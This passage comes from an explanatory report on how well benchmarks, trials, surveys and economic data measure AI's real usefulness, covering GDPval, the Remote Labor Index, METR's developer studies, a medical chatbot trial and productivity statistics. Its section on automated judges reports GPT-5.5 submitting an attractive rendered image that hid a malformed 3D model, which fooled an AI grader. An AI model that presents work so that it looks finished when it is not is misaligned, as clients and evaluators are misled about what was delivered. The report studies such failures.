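Some of the losses were easy to prevent. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling the model to inspect its pages before submitting them removed the squares, and better prompting raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other professionals to review deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the second professional thought the model's work was better. In about 29%, the professional judged the work bad or catastrophic, including about 3% where it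 was judged catastrophic. In most of the rest, the professional judged it usable but weaker than the human version.

All the models in this comparison are now several generations old, so the 47.6% figure reflects performance in late 2025 and is probably far too low for today's leading models.

### Would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also produced Humanity's Last Exam, took the tasks for their *Remote Labor Index* from the freelance market (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, including 3D models of products, floor plans, music and animated videos. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive had cost more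 than $10,000.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the AI's work is at least as good and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. They forgive small flaws if the freelancer's version has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At first, even the best agent, Manus, passed only six of 240 projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

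Rates then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic's published comparisons put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project out of 240, but Fable 5.2 leads by about 49, which is far too many to be explained by chance.

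The test setup changed along with the models. In the first round an average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, and one of the main scaffolds stopped after an hour by default. By mid-2026 an agent could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its work until it improved. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from this more generous setup. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also had the tools and the critic, and Fable 5 still did at least about twice as well as either, so the choice of model clearly mattered too.

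Hinchcliffe calculates that the leading score has doubled roughly every three months, but warns against projecting this forward. A rate of 41.3% can double only once more, since the maximum is 100%. A pass-or-fail standard can also make steady improvement look sudden, because gradually improving work counts as a failure until a client would accept it. When Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare AI deliverables with one another, newer models generally did better than older ones, even though nearly all of them were failing. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI mostly improves continuously and across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. The study used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, but covered only tasks that involve text.

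### One model, two very different scores

In autumn 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. A reader could have concluded from the first figure that AI was close to matching professionals, and from the second that it was nearly useless to them.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Freelancers, mostly on Upwork |
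| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Context | Detailed request, often with reference files | Client's brief and input files |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, drawings, video, audio |
| Judges | Members of the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject specialists |
| Standard | Preferred to the professional's work, or tied with it | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a client |

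Different acceptance standards explain only part of the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results. In both, evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as one professional's. The Remote Labor Index is stricter because its evaluators fail a project as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable, whereas a GDPval grader could prefer a flawed report to a worse one.

Task length probably isn't the main reason either. Win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline in success on the Remote Labor Index, so shorter projects of the same kinds might have been just as hard. Models could not do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they completed some digital art in minutes.

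The context in a prompt affects performance somewhat. GDPval's prompts can include guidance on where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to lay out the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed this guidance, cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. But Mazeika and colleagues also made sure their briefs contained enough information to finish the project, so missing context can't account for most of a gap this large.

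The kind of work best explains the difference between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores. Many GDPval tasks involve producing a document, and language models are good at writing. The Remote Labor Index excludes the content-writing category because AI could already do many of its projects. Much of the remaining work requires an agent to check what it has made by looking at a building from several angles, listening to a recording or playing a game, and the agents of 2025 were bad at these checks. Each score depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of tasks, and neither mix represents all the digital work that people pay for.

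### Replacing the judges with a program

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent that opens the project files and decides whether a client would accept the work. After the agent was tuned on earlier models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge could see this only by opening the 3D file.

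*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on fixed checks. The benchmark, led from the University of California, Berkeley, and released in June 2026, has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, although 323 were still waiting for a final quality check. Specialists supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks. For many tasks, a program first tests for a basic failure, such as a machine tool colliding with the part it is cutting, and gives no marks if it finds one. Otherwise it scores the quality of the result, for example by how closely the finished surface matches the specialist's.

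The benchmark can include only work whose results can be checked. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because nothing defines a correct answer, but would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original.

They sorted the public tasks into three overlapping tiers. The top agents each fully completed one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier (2.6%), and most agents completed none. With so few tasks, that result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%. The near-zero scores are also partly a result of the sorting, because this tier consists of the workflows that agents find hardest. OpenAI's Codex scaffold running GPT-5.5 completed 38.1% of the easiest tier and 24.0% of the tasks across all three. Claude Fable 5 was slightly behind overall at 22.0%, although it had more than doubled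 GPT-5.5's score on the Remote Labor Index. These launch results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

#### Code that passes its tests

An automatic check may also miss things that matter to the person receiving the work. METR, which has studied this in software, distinguishes algorithmic scoring, in which a program runs tests, from holistic scoring, in which a person judges the whole piece of work. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The researchers picked one attempt at each task at random and judged whether the project could accept it without substantial further work. They found that the agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood. The code might lack adequate tests of its own, break the project's formatting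 rules or be poorly written.

Eighteen tasks are too few for a precise rate, and the judges were METR's own researchers. In a larger study, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that these maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejection rate between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

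Maintainers sometimes reject good human work too, so METR included human-written solutions to measure how often this happened. As a hypothetical example, suppose maintainers accept 70% of the human solutions and 35% of the AI changes that pass the tests. The AI's adjusted acceptance rate is then 35/70, or 50%. METR's finding of roughly one half already includes this adjustment. If that rate held for a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would accept its first attempt on about 30% of the tasks.

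Maintainers rejected code because it was poorly written, broke other parts of the program or failed to do what the task required, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. Only the first reason is a matter of taste, and maintainers still have good reason to care about it, since someone will have to work with the code later. METR's study also found some evidence that quality, as judged by maintainers, was improving more slowly than test scores, but its data on this are weaker.

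METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. A human programmer whose change is rejected normally gets comments and tries again, but the agents could not do this. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Tests can also make the opposite error and reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, so a correct solution that takes a different approach can fail.

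### From a delivered file to a job

Even when human judges grade the work, benchmark designers have to choose tasks and package them so that a model can attempt them alone. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised proprietary software or conversations with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that require talking to the client. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession.

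In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes trying six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its capability index. This evidence comes from a single research organisation, whose work may be harder to delegate than most.

Judges also disagree about what good work is. On GDPval, two professionals who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Two people who each picked a winner by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Agreement on the Remote Labor Index was 94.4%, but this is weak evidence that judges agree on close decisions, because almost all the early work was plainly unacceptable. Two judges who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. However, when two of the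 paper's authors rechecked 50 randomly chosen comparisons, they found no good AI work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves, so judging should be harder now that a leading model passes 41% of projects.

A job also includes much that never appears in a delivered file, such as finding out what a client really wants and answering for mistakes. GDPval's 220 published tasks cover only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 occupational tasks its makers counted in O\*NET. Finding out whether employers need fewer people requires employment records.

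Someone must also check the AI's work, and this can use up most of the time it saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the average GDPval task takes a professional 404 minutes, while GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster, in roughly 4.5 minutes. But reviewing a deliverable took an average of 109 minutes. If the professional redoes the task whenever GPT-5's version is worse, which happens 61% of the time, the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the same procedure would have taken longer than working without AI.

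The time saved grows quickly as models improve. At a win rate of 80%, with the other figures unchanged, the total would be about 194 minutes, less than half the original time. The calculation understates the saving because a professional could often repair a weaker deliverable instead of starting again, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

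## Trials and surveys of people working with AI

The 11% saving calculated for GPT-5 assumes that a professional gives every task to the model, checks every result and redoes the bad ones. Few people work this methodically. People decide when to use AI, what to tell it and whether to believe its answer, and a poor decision at any of these points can lose much of the model's potential benefit. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and without it. A model that answers nearly every medical question correctly gives no uplift to a patient who leaves out the important symptom, and little to a doctor who already knew the answer.

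Comparing work done with and without AI can mislead. Suppose a programmer's hard tasks take four hours without AI and three with it, while her easy tasks take one hour. If she uses AI only for the hard ones, her records will show three hours per task with AI and one hour without, although AI saves her an hour every time she uses it. A randomized trial avoids this by using a coin toss to decide whether she may use AI on each task. Both groups of tasks will then have about the same mix of hard and easy ones, so any difference in average time beyond what luck could produce must come from the AI. Researchers can also randomize people instead of tasks. Either way, the method works only if people accept the result of the toss and finish the work in both groups.

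### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

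Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by about 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved about 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger cuts, of about 39% and 38%.

Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' overoptimism about the AI and their deep knowledge of their own projects, which left the AI little to add. The programmers were free to ignore the AI, so the slowdown means they often used it on work that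 it made slower.

Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a 56% speedup, but its participants were writing a very basic web server, a kind of program that is common in models' training data. Both results can hold, because AI may help a great deal with a small new program and still slow programmers down on a million lines of familiar code. Becker and colleagues measured their 19% slowdown with early-2025 tools and experts working on their own projects. They warned against applying the result to other settings, and thought that better models might soon speed up the same programmers.

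### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the returning programmers' result as proof of an 18% productivity boost, because METR considered the data unreliable.

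The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they kept certain tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. Withholding such tasks can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the first ten, the trial will show no saving. On all eleven, AI would cut her time from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%.

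This had happened to some extent in the first trial too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back important or daunting tasks in case he had to do them without AI. Withholding tasks limits the work to which the result applies, but it does not invalidate a randomized comparison of the tasks that remain. In the second trial, some programmers were also less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The completed work in the two groups was therefore no longer alike, which undermines the comparison.

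Measuring time had also become harder, because programmers would start an AI agent on one task and work on something else while they waited. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour too, which probably made people less willing to accept a ban on AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, and that its estimates were likely too low. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

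The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, and therefore that the tasks they withheld would have raised the average. Reanalysis cannot show by how much, because nobody timed those tasks.

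In February 2026 METR set out several ways to redesign the trial. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive sessions, so that people would tolerate the rules. It could assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks but would probably drive away even more of AI's keenest users. Or it could give everyone the same task, which would be less realistic than having people do their own work. METR also considered relying more on surveys and records of use, and one of its researchers had already tried to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains by using transcripts of METR staff working with coding agents.

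### Comparing one model with another

METR tried the fixed-task design later that year, this time giving every participant an AI model. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

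This is the gain over a weaker model, so the gain over no AI could be larger. But it comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work that suits AI best, and the study was a pilot, meant mainly to test the method.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, reached a less favourable conclusion from a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua followed 297 programmers who had used it on public projects, most of whom switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. She compared them with 8,908 programmers who worked with Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. Subtracting one group's change from the other's should remove the effect of anything else that affected everyone that month, such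 as a holiday.

Her main measure was the share of proposed code changes that the project accepted, or "merged", within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. In five other releases she studied, the merge rate of programmers who switched to the newer model fell by 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2.

Hua's measure has the same weakness as a saturated benchmark. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had 92.7% of their changes merged within a week, so a perfect model could have added only about seven points. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the programmers who wrote them had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge is weak evidence of quality. The number of changes merged each week is a better measure, but Hua could estimate it reliably only for the ordinary upgrades.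 Programmers who switched merged 2.4% more changes than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

Her study is good evidence that a lead of 5 to 18 points on SWE-bench Pro does not produce a large jump in the number of finished changes. It cannot show whether each change took less effort or accomplished more, so it does not contradict METR's pilot, which also compared models that were further apart. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension, its former users named it in only 26.9% of their changes, compared with 82.3% before. Many people with access to the stronger model evidently saw no need for it in most of their work.

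### Medical decisions by members of the public

The widest known gap between what models can do alone and what people achieve with them comes from a medical trial at the University of Oxford led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

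The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to be in a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
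| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than people with a model | No significant difference from people with a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people with a model. For example, a success rate of one third among people with a model would correspond to about 47% in the control group.

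Much of the models' knowledge did not reach the participants' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, probably because people had not told them enough. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. People were also hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers. The models also caused some of the failures. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

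Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 related questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Using a language model to play the patient did not predict the results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

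The participants were not ill, and real patients might describe their own symptoms more fully, or less clearly if they were frightened. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which an ordinary search works well. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. MedQA does not test this ability, so a higher MedQA score would be poor evidence of it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

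Models also do well on biology benchmarks, but laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of procedures for eight weeks. At random, 77 were assigned to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the main workflow, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect on completion. From all the evidence, including partial progress, Hong and colleagues concluded that the models gave a modest benefit at most.

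### What workers say they gain

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they produce much larger estimates of AI's benefits. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Questions about the value of the work produced lower medians, from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. In one version, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, an employer would need to replace them.

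Speed and value differ mainly because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is four hours instead of 120. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the person can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, the person would not have spent three weeks on that website. If it is worth as much as eight hours of their ordinary work, the week produced 44 hours' worth of value instead of 40, a gain of only 10%. Value can also grow faster than speed, when AI makes possible important work that the person could not have done at all.

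A trial like METR's first one mostly avoids this problem, because the programmers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. The survey lacked this safeguard, and nobody checked the answers against measured output. Respondents estimated their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. Programmers in the first trial believed they had saved 20% of their time, which implies a similar gain of 1.25 times, but they had actually slowed down. The two groups did different work, but the comparison shows that self-reports can agree and still be wrong.

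METR has other reasons to think the survey's answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. However, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests that people believe the benefit is at least sizeable.

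Estimates based on output have similar problems. Kwa (2026) infers from the growth in merged code that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done as before. But he assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

### Are trials out of date when they appear?

The participant who wrote about METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to cite its result three months later. Models improve quickly, while recruiting people for a trial, observing them and analysing the data all take time.

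| Study | Data from | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues (medical decisions) | August to October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Becker and colleagues (programming) | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues (laboratory biology) | June to August 2025 | February 2026 |

The objection is correct about the size of the effects. The 19% slowdown is not a valid estimate of what a programmer gains from a late-2026 model, and METR does not use it as one. Patients might also do better now with a chatbot than with a search engine.

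Defenders of trials reply that a new benchmark score, though up to date, doesn't measure uplift. In a press release from the Oxford Internet Institute, the medical trial's senior author compares releasing a medical chatbot on the strength of standard tests to approving a drug without clinical trials. Inferring uplift from a score requires an assumption about how people will use the model. In the medical trial, the natural assumption was that people with a knowledgeable assistant would know more, and it was false. An old trial is still good evidence that such an inference can fail. A company that says its new model has solved the problem would need a new trial to show it.

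Faster designs can reduce the delay. A fixed task takes a day, and Hua published her results about four months after Fable 5 returned. But comparing two models doesn't show how either compares with using no AI, which is becoming harder to test. METR notes that trials may also grow more expensive, because work done without AI takes increasingly long relative to work done with it. Bowley doubts that a controlled trial is still practical when everyone uses AI. He also points out that METR timed individuals on separate tasks, whereas most programmers work in teams, where code finished in half the time may still wait just as long for review.

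## Records of AI in use outside tests

Controlled trials are becoming impractical because so many people now use AI, but that use leaves records that researchers can study. These records cover tasks that people actually needed done, where mistakes have real consequences. They are good evidence of what happened, but much weaker evidence of how much of it AI caused, because there is no control group. If a law firm buys an AI system and then takes on more cases, for example, it may have been growing anyway, and nobody can observe the same firm in the same year without AI.

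### Solved mathematical problems

In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that no test set could have contained, because nobody knew the answers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, lists the main ones. OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September. In October it released hundreds of results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. It and Navier–Stokes are both on the famous list of Millennium problems, and skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another problem on the list would be solved by the end of the year.

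Few benchmark results are as well checked as this proof. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the checks that followed within a day. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code. Two programs confirmed that the proved theorem is exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

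A solved problem is strong evidence of the best a system can do under favourable conditions, but weak evidence of its average performance, because people hear about the successes and rarely about the failures. Suppose a system has one chance in a thousand of solving each open problem. If its developer tries 4,000 problems, the chance of at least one solution is 98%. A system that nearly always fails can therefore still produce a success, just as it can score well on pass@k when k is very large.

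OpenAI's October release is more informative because the company also published how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days. A rate of 6% is extraordinary for problems that had defeated specialists, but a user who relied on the model for such problems would usually not get a full solution. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, so the rate probably depends heavily on which problems the company chooses.

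The effort behind each result also varies. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from OpenAI, puts the average at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. One of the most important results in the release, which ruled out part of the region where exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis could lie, did not come from the standard procedure. The proof of the full hypothesis took months of expert-guided work with Claude, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). An ordinary customer who types one request does not have that time or expert guidance.

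Williams suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that a model could prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Three days before the Riemann proof, Hong reported that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

### The price of a given score

Once a model has an ability, cost determines how widely people can use it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later,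 GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of more than 700-fold.

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found falls of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

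These estimates share the benchmarks' weaknesses. If GPT-5.6 Luna was trained more than o3 on questions like GPQA's, the price of the underlying ability has fallen less than the price of a given score. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

Subsidies from investors may well have contributed to the fall in price, but they could explain only a small part of it. One reader objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so better technology isn't the only cause. Selling a model for half of what it costs to run would account for a factor of two out of more than 700.

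Another reader expected the price of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly, because people still have to check it. The earlier calculation for GDPval supports this. GPT-5 accounted for only 4.5 of the 360 minutes, so even an instant, free model of the same quality would have left about 355.

### Use and revenue

*The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled by October 2026. It also introduces a tool for exploring ChatGPT use, based on metadata from 8.3 million messages. People who use a product nearly every day presumably find it useful, but counts of users and messages don't measure how good the answers were. Someone who asks the same question five times because the first four answers were wrong adds five messages to the count.

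Revenue from AI is better evidence of its value. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He accepts that price can differ from value, but thinks competition from open models usually keeps the price below what the work is worth to the customer.

By this measure, growth has been very fast. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to the company's filing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue had been $4.7 billion in the first quarter (Williams 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*) and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. In November, Ehsan (2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run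 Rate*) described a surge within a single month and a warning in the filing that growth might slow sharply. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year; at the third quarter's pace, it would have been $68 billion.

Falling prices make revenue harder to interpret. Anthropic said that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. If customers had used the models just as much without these reductions, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Revenue can therefore understate growth in use. It can also overstate the benefit of AI, since a company may pay for it for a year before finding out whether it helps.

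The sums are still small compared with the wages of the people whose work AI might do. Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States, and $81 billion is less than 3% of that. Anthropic is only one seller, but its customers also include people outside the United States and in many other occupations.

### Productivity and hours worked

If AI were already making the whole economy much more productive, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The table gives US figures for businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

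| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |

The 4.9% is the highest quarterly rate since 2020, but it is annualized, so it shows growth over a full year at that quarter's pace. Growth within the quarter was about 1.2%, as much as in the previous three quarters combined. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the estimates change as better data arrive. The preliminary figure for the quarter was 3.6%, and the full-year figure also rose, from 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

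Productivity growth since 2019 has been well above that of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. AI was not in wide use for much of the period since 2019, so it can't explain all of the improvement on the previous cycle.

An effect of realistic size would be hard to detect in these figures. Suppose AI let people do a tenth of all work 20% faster, and nothing else changed. Output per hour would rise by about 1.7%, or less than 0.6 points a year if spread over three years. The latest revision alone moved the annual figure by 0.3 points.

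Total hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year and did not change in the third quarter. AI has evidently not caused a large fall in the total amount of work, though hours could have grown faster without it. New jobs in one kind of office work could also offset losses in another, which the total would not show. Workers received 52.7% of output as pay, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. A low share would be expected if machines were replacing labour, but the statistic cannot distinguish this from other possible causes.

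### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology changes the economy only as fast as people adopt it, however quickly its capabilities improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a company creates a new language model (invention), someone turns it into a better legal research tool (innovation), and many law firms adopt the tool (diffusion). A model benchmark measures the invention, but Narayanan points out that it cannot show whether products built on the model are useful.

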